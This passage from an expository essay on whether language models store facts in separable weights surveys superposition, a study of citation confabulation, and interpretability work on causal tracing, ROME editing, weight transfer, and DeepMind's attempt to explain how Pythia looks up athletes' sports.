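Egan seems right that causes need not be separable at every level of description, so beliefs can still be causes even if they share weights. But someone who wants to move one fact into another network needs to find something in the weights that can be moved, even if the fact is a cause at a higher level of description.

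Egan also cited a simple network from *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994), in which one can add or delete a single representation even though the network stores it in a distributed way. The paper presented the network as a counterexample to the idea that whenever the connections that encode one item are active, every other item they encode must be active too. Such a network can show that items stored in a distributed way can be separable, but not that backpropagation makes them separable or that they are separable in large networks.

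Clark later moved away from asking about causes in the wiring. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich reports that Clark came to hold that people who talk of beliefs are mostly describing behaviour, and don't commit themselves to beliefs being straightforward causes. Stich replied that philosophers should find out what ordinary people think instead of announcing it. He was also no longer convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them, and cited a forthcoming reply to Clark and Smolensky that he had written with Ted Warfield. By this point the argument was mainly about the word "belief", and neither man had withdrawn the description of the weights as superposed.

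For decoding, the most important objection to Ramsey and colleagues is that trained networks may keep their facts separate in some code that no one has found. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking through the memory. The sentence is still separate from the others, because someone who understood the system could erase it and leave them unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no argument that came close to ruling out such a code in networks, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their case, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it. Much of the later work on splitting a network's weights into components is in effect a search for such a code.

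### Why a network would overlap its features

Network A shows that training can mix facts together, but not why mixing them would help a network. Elhage and colleagues gave an explanation in 2022 using toy models, networks small enough for people to inspect completely. In their account, a network represents properties of its input, called *features*, as directions in its activations. There may be more useful features than dimensions. If most of the features are absent from any one input, the network can give them overlapping directions and they will seldom interfere with each other.

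The three keys from the basketball example show how this works. Suppose each arrow now stands for a feature that is either present, with strength 1, or absent. The network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which removes the interference. If two features are present, each is read at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three readings are 0.

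Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the features occur. Suppose that each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 99.3% of inputs contain at most one feature, and the network reads those perfectly. The alternative is to give two features directions at right angles and leave out the third, which fails on the 5% of inputs that contain the third feature. Overlapping directions fail on only 0.7%. If $p$ is the chance that a feature is present, the failure rates are

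$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \;\text{ with overlap,} \qquad p \;\text{ without it}$$

Overlap has the lower failure rate as long as each feature is present less than half of the time. It causes few failures when features are rare, and most things a language model has to represent, such as a particular basketball player, are absent from nearly every sentence.

The account doesn't carry over directly from features to facts, because a stored fact is never absent from the weights. In the linear memory, the fact about Phelps affects every answer about Jordan, however rarely anyone asks about Phelps. An MLP can reduce this cross-talk because its ReLU can set neurons to zero. A neuron that stays at zero for Phelps, like the Michael Jordan neuron in Sanderson and Sun's example, has no effect on the answer about Phelps, whatever its column of weights contains. A network with many such neurons could store facts in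 shared weights with little cross-talk.

### What large models show

Daniel Dennett and other critics of Ramsey and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a network like theirs on even a few thousand propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related complaint that such simple networks, in which information flows only from input to output, cannot account for short-term memory. Language models have resolved the doubt about scale by recalling millions of facts, and researchers can now check whether facts share weights in networks that do something useful.

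The most direct evidence concerns directions, and *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such results. Two groups, led by Bricken and Templeton, used sparse autoencoders to confirm that working language models superpose features in their activations. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and found that their representation vectors all overlap with one another by a similar, small amount. The squared overlap is proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector.

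Random directions also behave this way. In vectors as long as GPT-3's, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.009. That is negligible for any one pair, but in a linear memory of that width with ten thousand facts on random keys, the overlaps would add up to cross-talk of about 0.9, nearly as large as the value being recalled. Real models have many layers and ReLU-like functions to suppress the noise. Still, their representations are plainly not at right angles to each other, as they would have to be for each fact to have a key that no other fact disturbs.

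Smith and colleagues looked for the effects of interference in what models recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public databases, and another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Recall quality is the product of these two scores and ranges from 0 to 1. The first author co-founded the checking service, but the other authors tested it against human reviewers, and it never passed an invented reference as real.

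Their theory starts from the same sum as the linear memory, with every value set to 1. Recalling an item returns its own signal plus its overlap with every other item. They assume that the signal gets stronger the more often the item occurs in the training data, and that a larger model has more dimensions, which lowers the typical overlap. Recall succeeds when the signal rises above the interference. For the main analysis they fitted a curve to 16 models of between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

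$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves its recall about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many publications.

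Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality across models and topics, and adding the topic brings this to 60%. The rest is due to other factors, such as differences in training. Models with the same number of parameters differed by as much as 0.23 in quality.

Bigger models mainly improve on obscure material. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would have to be about thirty times larger to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The smallest models' errors came more from filling in a template than from misremembering. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*,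 with different years of publication.

All this fits a model whose facts share weights and interfere with one another, but it also fits a model that stores each fact separately, like a filing cabinet with one drawer per fact. A bigger model would have more drawers. If training filled them with common facts first, bigger models would recall more facts and the extra ones would be obscure, as Smith and colleagues found. They also found many references to real papers with some details wrong. Interference could explain these errors, but so could separate drawers for a paper's title and year, with one of the two empty.

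Smith and colleagues describe their curve as consistent with superposition, not as proof of it. They had no access to the models' training data, and the number of publications on a topic reflects both how often each fact appears and how many different facts there are to learn. The study is good evidence that small models lose rare facts first, but weak evidence about whether those facts share weights with others.

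Better evidence would show one fact interfering with another, which would not happen if each fact were stored separately, as in a filing cabinet. Smith and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues that comes closer. It describes knowledge overshadowing, in which frequent knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. The linear memory does this too. Suppose the training text mentions Jordan more often than James or Phelps, so the network adds Jordan's fact three times and each of the others once. Then $W$ becomes (3, √3), and the output for James falls from 1 to 0. A fourth mention of Jordan lowers it to −1/2, which wrongly indicates that LeBron James does not play basketball.

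Overshadowing doesn't prove that the two facts share weights, though. They could be stored in separate weights and compete only when the model chooses between possible answers. The sparse entity cells that Yona and colleagues reported are also a reason not to assume that all facts share weights to the same extent. To tell whether facts interfere in storage or only when the model chooses an answer, one has to find the weights it uses to recall a fact, change them, and see which other facts change.

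## Tracing how a fact is retrieved, and testing the trace by editing

The Michael Jordan neuron in Sanderson and Sun's example affects the output only if later parts of the network take the information it adds, carry it to the end of the sentence, and turn it into a high score for the word "basketball". If the neuron also adds his team and number, something has to pick out the sport when the question is about sport. A stored fact is therefore useless without a mechanism to retrieve it. MYCIN's rules needed one too, but people had written its inference engine and knew how it worked. In a neural network, the mechanism consists of more trained weights, and someone who wants to move a fact has to work out what they do.

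### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) retrieve facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. They mainly did this by stopping the last position in the prompt from attending to certain earlier words. If the right answer became much less likely, the blocked attention had been carrying important information. They blocked several neighbouring layers at once, because information stopped at one layer could cross at the next.

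The researchers found that the model retrieves a fact in three stages. In the first, for a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the early MLPs add many attributes of the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject. To measure this, they converted the vector at that position into scores for words, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers, nearly half did. GPT-J's list for Joe Montana included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of words that appeared by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

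Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject.

In the third stage, the last position attends to the subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking this step lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer ranked first among all words in the update that at least one attention layer added to the last position. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. So attention selects heavily from the subject's vector, and a copy of that vector would be a poor substitute for the answer.

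Attention layers store some facts as well as retrieving them. Each layer consists of parallel units called heads. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2, and some heads held hundreds of them. Copying only the MLPs would therefore leave out some of the facts.

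Converting vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the blocking experiments don't depend on it. More importantly, the roles of MLPs and attention may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

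### Several partial answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at the last position, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. The layers only add to the vector there, and the step from the final vector to word scores is nearly linear, so one can calculate how much each head or MLP contributes to the score of each word.

They found four kinds of contribution. *Subject heads* attend to the subject and add attributes associated with it. *Relation heads* attend to the relation and add many possible answers of the right type, such as a range of sports, whoever the subject is. *Mixed heads* do both. The MLPs at the last position mostly add the same sort of answers as the relation heads.

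Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject heads add 2 points each to "basketball" and "Chicago", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". "Basketball" gets 4 points and every other word gets at most 2, so the margin between the right answer and the best wrong answer is 2 points. Either group of heads alone would give a margin of zero, because each adds as much to a wrong answer as to "basketball".

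A subject head may also raise the score of an attribute that is irrelevant to the prompt. With the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still adds a good deal to the score for "basketball". This usually does little harm, because other contributions raise the scores for countries. Chughtai and colleagues compare this combination of contributions to a test for multiples of six that adds one point for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3, then subtracts 1.5. The total is positive for 12 and negative for 8, although no part of the test contains a list of multiples of six.

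The prompts were hand-written and fairly few, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the model's ten most likely words. If the finding holds more widely, a search for the place where the model settles on "basketball" will find several places that contribute to the answer, none of which determines it alone. Removing one of them may reduce the margin by which the model favors "basketball" without changing its answer, which is the problem Stich raised for Clark's test of whether a belief caused an action.

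The route from Jordan to basketball also runs in only one direction, so strengthening it need not strengthen the route from basketball to Jordan. In Prolog, by contrast, the line `plays(jordan, basketball)` can be used to answer both "What does Jordan play?" and "Who plays basketball?" Chughtai and colleagues offer the network's one-way retrieval as a partial explanation of the *reversal curse*, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail on "B is A".

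### Damaging a run and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by a different method, called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is Seattle:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
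2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. If Seattle becomes likely again, that vector carried information that matters for the answer.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps how much restoring each vector helps. For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

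Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. This fits the first stage described by Geva and colleagues, who emphasize earlier layers more. Causal tracing measures only activations, so Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite a fact in the weights of those MLPs to test whether it is stored there.

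### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of an MLP as a linear associative memory, like the two-weight network that stored which athletes play basketball. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations that the MLP produces at the end of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random openings. The value $v_*$ is what the MLP should output so that the model gives the new answer. ROME then replaces the matrix $W$ with

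$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the directions in which other keys tend to lie. Including $C$ in the update reduces the change along those directions, so the layer's outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

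In the two-weight network, this method makes the network classify Phelps as a basketball player by changing the weights from (1, √3) to (−1/2, −√3/2). The output for Phelps is then +1, as required, but the outputs for Jordan and James fall to −1/2, so the network now classifies them as non-players. No edit to the weights could make all three outputs positive, because the three keys add up to zero and so the outputs do too. A real MLP has thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room to change one fact without disturbing the others.

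ROME finds $v_*$ by optimization rather than reading it from the network. It replaces the MLP's output with a trial vector, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts the vector until the model outputs the desired answer. A penalty discourages changes in the model's output about what the subject is. The method uses the layers above as a black box to score each trial vector, so it doesn't require knowing what any entry of $v_*$ means.

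Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of facts paired with false replacements. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often the model kept the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
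|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both before and after the edit, it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing what the model writes about the Space Needle doesn't change what it writes about Seattle's landmark, and changing that takes a second edit.

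The small loss on similar subjects shows that an editing method can change one fact without much harm to related facts. It doesn't show that the fact has its own weights, because ROME's update generally alters every entry in the matrix.

On average, ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, the same locations that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores its facts. That natural inference rests on averages over many facts, so the two methods might still disagree about any particular fact.

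### Where tracing points and where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and nine layers between the first and the last. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and measured how far its probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and that is where one should edit it, the two measurements should correlate.

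They did not. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero.

| What predicts the success of a ROME edit | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. This table would be weak evidence by itself, because the results varied too little for tracing to predict much. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite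 noise in the subject, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what the others contribute. This fits the additive picture, in which a large enough new contribution outweighs the rest at whichever layer it is added. Chughtai and colleagues mention a similar point by Thibodeau, that ROME may just introduce a "loud" fact.

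A successful edit therefore shows only that changing those weights can change the answer, not that the old answer was stored there or that the editor has read the fact correctly. The mismatch doesn't show that tracing is wrong, either. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where edits work best on average. They tested only two models, of up to 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts.

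In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited randomly chosen places as a control, which most earlier work had not done. They studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, changing 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than changing random ones. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. Editing a single head matched the result of training the whole model for five of the 24 heads they tried. Because truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a stored fact, the experiment tests what edits can prove and gives little evidence about where facts are stored.

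Tracing can also point to different layers when the same fact is worded differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to claim that a single layer holds the fact.

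Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, edited facts through the relation instead of the subject. With ROME on GPT-J, these edits succeeded 100% of the time when tested through the relation but only 30.95% when tested through the subject. Edits through the subject carried over much better, scoring 99.99% and 91.37% on the two tests. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately. This again assumes that edits show where knowledge is stored, but the figures do show that an edit can change one way of reaching a fact and leave another mostly intact.

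Finding the right place doesn't guarantee a working edit either. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied a method related to ROME to masked diffusion models, which start with a row of masked words and fill them in over several steps, often out of order. The best place to edit was the same as in ordinary models, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Edits with one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but edits with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models.

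The loss came from how these models produce an answer. To make Lionel Messi's team "Inter Miami", the editor finds a value that works when both words are masked. The model then fills in one word and must predict the other from a half-finished answer, and nobody had tested the value in that case. Most of the lost performance returned when Park and Jo included half-finished answers in the optimisation, so the edit had been in the right place.

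### More than one path to the same fact

Hase and colleagues compared layers one at a time, but recalling a fact may take several layers together. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can give the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model already answered correctly with a single token.

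Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They first find the layer at which the model has finished processing the name. To do this, they freeze the name's vectors at some layer, so that every later layer receives the same ones. The earliest layer at which they can do this and still get "German" is the one they are looking for. On average, it was layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen, counting from zero.

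They then try to skip layers before that point. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the model outputs "English", and save the activations. Next they feed Merkel's initial vectors straight into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with Gates's activations. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 changes the output to "English", but a jump to layer 4 leaves it as "German". They therefore keep layer 4 and try the longest possible jump from its output, which reaches layer 8. They repeat this until the subject's vectors are enough to produce the answer.

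The resulting *minimal paths* averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as a step. The paths skipped at least one layer 33.1% of the time in Llama and 78.6% of the time in Qwen. So recalling a fact usually takes several layers, which need not be adjacent.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across many layers, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their experiment supports. They acknowledge that a layer on the path may extract part of the answer from its weights, or may only prepare the vector for a later layer or put the extracted answer into a usable form. Even if all six steps are necessary, one layer could store the fact while the others prepare the vector or translate the answer.

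When the search continued past its normal end point, it found a different path for the same fact in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, averaging 9.47 and 10.47 steps, and ended much deeper in the model. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked. If models really use these paths as backups, removing a fact from the first path might not stop the model from recalling it.

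It isn't clear that the model uses these backup paths in a normal run. The deeper layers receive vectors that already contain the answer, so they may never have to compute it. Hochman and colleagues say the paths could be remnants of training. They also point out that their search is greedy, always taking the longest jump that works without trying every combination, so it probably misses some paths.

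To check whether Gates's activations had distorted the results, they filled the skipped layers with frozen Merkel vectors instead. The average lengths of the main paths hardly changed, at 5.88 and 7.92. The alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama, so their depth depends partly on the method.

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the finished vectors for Merkel are enough by themselves. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer on the main paths.

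| What the researchers supply at the subject's position | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The normal path, then Gates's vectors in all later layers | 99.50% | 99.40% |
| Gates's vectors until the path ends, then Merkel's finished vectors | 44.50% | 56.05% |
| Merkel's finished vectors on the path and after it, Gates's in skipped layers | 34.45% | 53.20% |
| Merkel's finished vectors in every layer | 37.00% | 62.65% |

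The first row shows that the model needs the finished vectors. In the second row, later layers that have not had the earlier steps receive finished vectors taken from another run. About half of the answers are wrong, even though the vectors are the right ones and the layers that read them are intact.

One reason is that attention at later words also reads the subject's vectors while the layers are still building them. In 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path had to pass information to later words. Supplying the finished vectors from the start doesn't solve this, and in Qwen it does worse than supplying them late. The path can therefore be correct even if the fact can't be extracted from any single point on it.

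### Moving the weights themselves

A model's permanent copy of a fact has to come from its weights. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught four models invented facts, such as which real actors had starred together in films that don't exist. They then ran the original models, substituting the newly trained weights only at certain tokens. Using the new weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer worked nearly as well as using the fully retrained model. Using them everywhere except those two places produced almost no correct answers.

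This is good evidence that the two positions matter, but it doesn't isolate a fact that can be moved between models. At each chosen position, Nief and colleagues swapped in all of the retrained model's weights. They also put those weights into the same model as it was before retraining, which already represented actors and films in nearly the same way.

In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) moved weights between less compatible models, from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, while the smaller has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. They compared methods that chose weights from the larger model, in some cases by their importance for a task, reduced them to fit the smaller one, and added them to it without further training.

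The smaller model originally scored 44.20 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the larger one scored 52.90. After some transfers, the smaller model's score fell to 22.95, about what guessing would achieve with four options. An existing method that located the weights by how sensitive the task was to them did better, but still lowered the score by 5.70 points.

Further training repaired the damage. After training on 1,000 examples, the smaller model scored 49.60 on the knowledge test when the added weights came from the larger model, and 49.73 when they started as random numbers. The improvement on that test therefore apparently came from the training examples rather than from the larger model's weights. The transferred weights gave better results than random ones in mathematics and programming, but starting values taken from the smaller model's own weights gave better scores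 on all four tests.

These transfers involved large blocks of weights for whole tasks. A single fact might be easier to move, but the two models' directions would still be mismatched. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) therefore requires aligning the two models' representations for the transfer.

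## Taking the lookup apart

Tan and colleagues moved blocks of weights between models without knowing what each weight did. Someone who knew how every weight contributed to recalling Michael Jordan's sport could transfer only those contributions, rewriting them in the other model's directions. Researchers have made two serious attempts to understand a network at this level. Google DeepMind started with a set of facts and searched for the mechanism that looks them up. A group at the company Goodfire split the weights of a small model into parts and worked out what the parts did.

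### Cutting the model down to five layers

In December 2023, the Google DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, published its attempt to explain how Pythia 2.8B looks up the sports of 1,500 athletes, who each play baseball, basketball or American football. The prompts began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, and the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This filter probably let in some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for a thousand athletes whose sports it hadn't learned, it would be right about 333 times. The team set the threshold at 50% to limit such cases.

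The team then removed as much of the model as it could, working back from the answer. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the end of the athlete's name. Multiplying this head's weights by the model's output vectors for the three sports gives one direction per sport. The dot product of the name's vector with each direction is the score for that sport. This readout could replace everything the model does from layer 16 onwards.

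The same readout worked on much earlier layers, and the model needed only the athlete's name from the prompt. Attention mattered only in the first two layers, where it combines the parts of the name. For two-token names, such as Michael Jordan, the team could replace those two layers with a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
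| The whole model, on athletes chosen because it gets them right | 100% |
| Readout in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 on, readout after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the readout after layer 6 | 85% |
| Summed name vectors and the MLPs of layers 2 to 6, two-token names only | 86% |

The last row describes a stack of five MLPs that turns a name into a sport. The stack came from a pretrained language model and had no separate training for this task.

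This worked as a way of reading content. The readout directions came from the model's own weights, so anyone can find an athlete's sport with three dot products. The choice of these five layers was somewhat arbitrary, because the team could have ended the stack at almost any layer between 4 and 15. The model may also have ways to retrieve an athlete's sport without these five MLPs, like the backup paths Hochman and colleagues found for other facts.

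### Two guesses about the lookup

The remaining question was how the five MLPs turn a name into a sport. Their input is the sum of a first-name representation and a last-name representation, so "Michael Jordan" plus "Tim Duncan" equals "Michael Duncan" plus "Tim Jordan". A linear readout of this input can't give high scores to the two basketball players without also giving a high score to at least one of the mixed-up names. The MLPs therefore have to respond to the combination of first and last name, as Sanderson and Sun's Michael Jordan neuron does.

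Google DeepMind tested two explanations. In the simpler one, *single-step detokenization*, many neurons each recognise a combination of names directly and output everything the model has stored about that person. Each neuron would do this for several athletes, with several neurons covering each athlete. The team tested three predictions of this explanation, and all three failed.

If every neuron works directly from the names, the MLPs shouldn't need each other's output. The team cut the connections between pairs of MLPs but left their connections to the readout intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from the layer 2 MLP.

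The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and his role in the film *Space Jam*. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average over all the athletes and measured how this changed the probability of each right answer. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated only for his draft year (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

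Finally, the neurons that feed the readout should combine the two names themselves. To check this, the team calculated a neuron's *non-linear excess*:

$$E = a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{other}+\text{Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael}+\text{other}) + a(\text{neither})$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's average activation for names of each type. For a neuron that is on only for Michael Jordan, $E$ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For one that counts matching names, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Nanda's team measured what share of the total excess in each neuron's output arose within that neuron. The median share was about 23%, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining. The team considered this strong evidence but warned against relying too heavily on such a complicated measurement.

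In the other explanation, *hash and lookup*, the early MLPs scramble the sum into a code that is nearly unique to each full name, and the later ones detect the codes and write out the attributes. Even random weights could do the scrambling fairly well, so all the knowledge would be in the later layers.

In this strong form, the idea also failed. If it were true, nobody could read a sport from the scrambled codes, and the early MLPs would treat famous and unknown names alike. Instead, the accuracy of a trained linear readout rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5, and the early MLPs produced larger outputs for famous names. The MLPs did break up the sum, though. Their outputs were typically 60% to 70% of the way to losing the relationship between the real and mixed-up names. A looser version, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also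 store some knowledge, fits all these results, but it would also fit many others, and the team found it extremely hard to test.

They did find one neuron in layer 5 that made some sense on its own. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", and part of its effect was to amplify a baseball signal that was already there. Deleting this neuron would weaken the answers for many baseball players without cleanly removing any one player's sport.

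Nanda's team at Google DeepMind concluded that it had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal. The team suspected that memorised facts may leave no meaningful intermediate steps to find. It may also have looked at the wrong units or had too little data, since 1,500 facts are too few for learning much about the roles of some 50,000 neurons.

### Neurons that identify a person

Later work found neurons that are easier to interpret, at least in one model. Yona and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. For 200 popular entities, 99% of the best candidates were in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama, in layer 2, was also the best match for most misspellings and variants of his name.

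Multiplying that neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal score and left recall for Donald Trump almost unchanged. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The test doesn't show that the neuron is necessary for recall, because reversing and tripling its output gives later layers a strong misleading signal, whereas removing the neuron would only take a signal away.

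Yona and colleagues also activated an entity's neuron in prompts that didn't name the entity. They replaced the name with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave the X an average entity vector, and activated the neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may inflate the result. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

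These results seem to conflict with the finding that different neurons matter for different facts about Michael Jordan. Both can be true if an early neuron identifies the person and later neurons supply the attributes, or if Pythia and Qwen work differently. Either way, Obama's neuron doesn't contain his wife's name. If it were copied into another model, that model's later layers wouldn't be trained to connect its signal with her.

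### Splitting the weights into parts

Neurons may not be the right units for reading a lookup. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an optimiser to look for better ones. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each $u_c v_c^T$ is a *rank-one part*. It takes the dot product of the input with its reading direction $v_c$, multiplies its writing direction $u_c$ by the result, and adds that to the output. In a linear associative memory, each stored fact is a part like this, with the key as its reading direction and the value as its writing direction. The remainder $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the rank-one parts.

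Any matrix can be split into rank-one parts in countless ways. The weights (1, √3) in the basketball example could have come from three athletes or from one. Bushnaq and colleagues choose between the possible splits by running the network on text and finding out which parts it needs at each token:

1. They allow many parts per matrix, possibly more than it has rows or columns, because superposed items may need them.
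2. A separate network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. They multiply every part by a number between its estimated importance and 1. A necessary part stays whole, while a removable one may shrink or disappear.
4. They run the model with these altered weights and compare its output with the original. Sometimes they choose the multipliers at random. At other times an adversary, which is another optimisation process, searches for the multipliers that do the most damage.
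5. They adjust the parts and the importance estimates to reduce the damage, while keeping the total importance low and the remainder small. A further penalty encourages the method to split up parts that do unrelated jobs.

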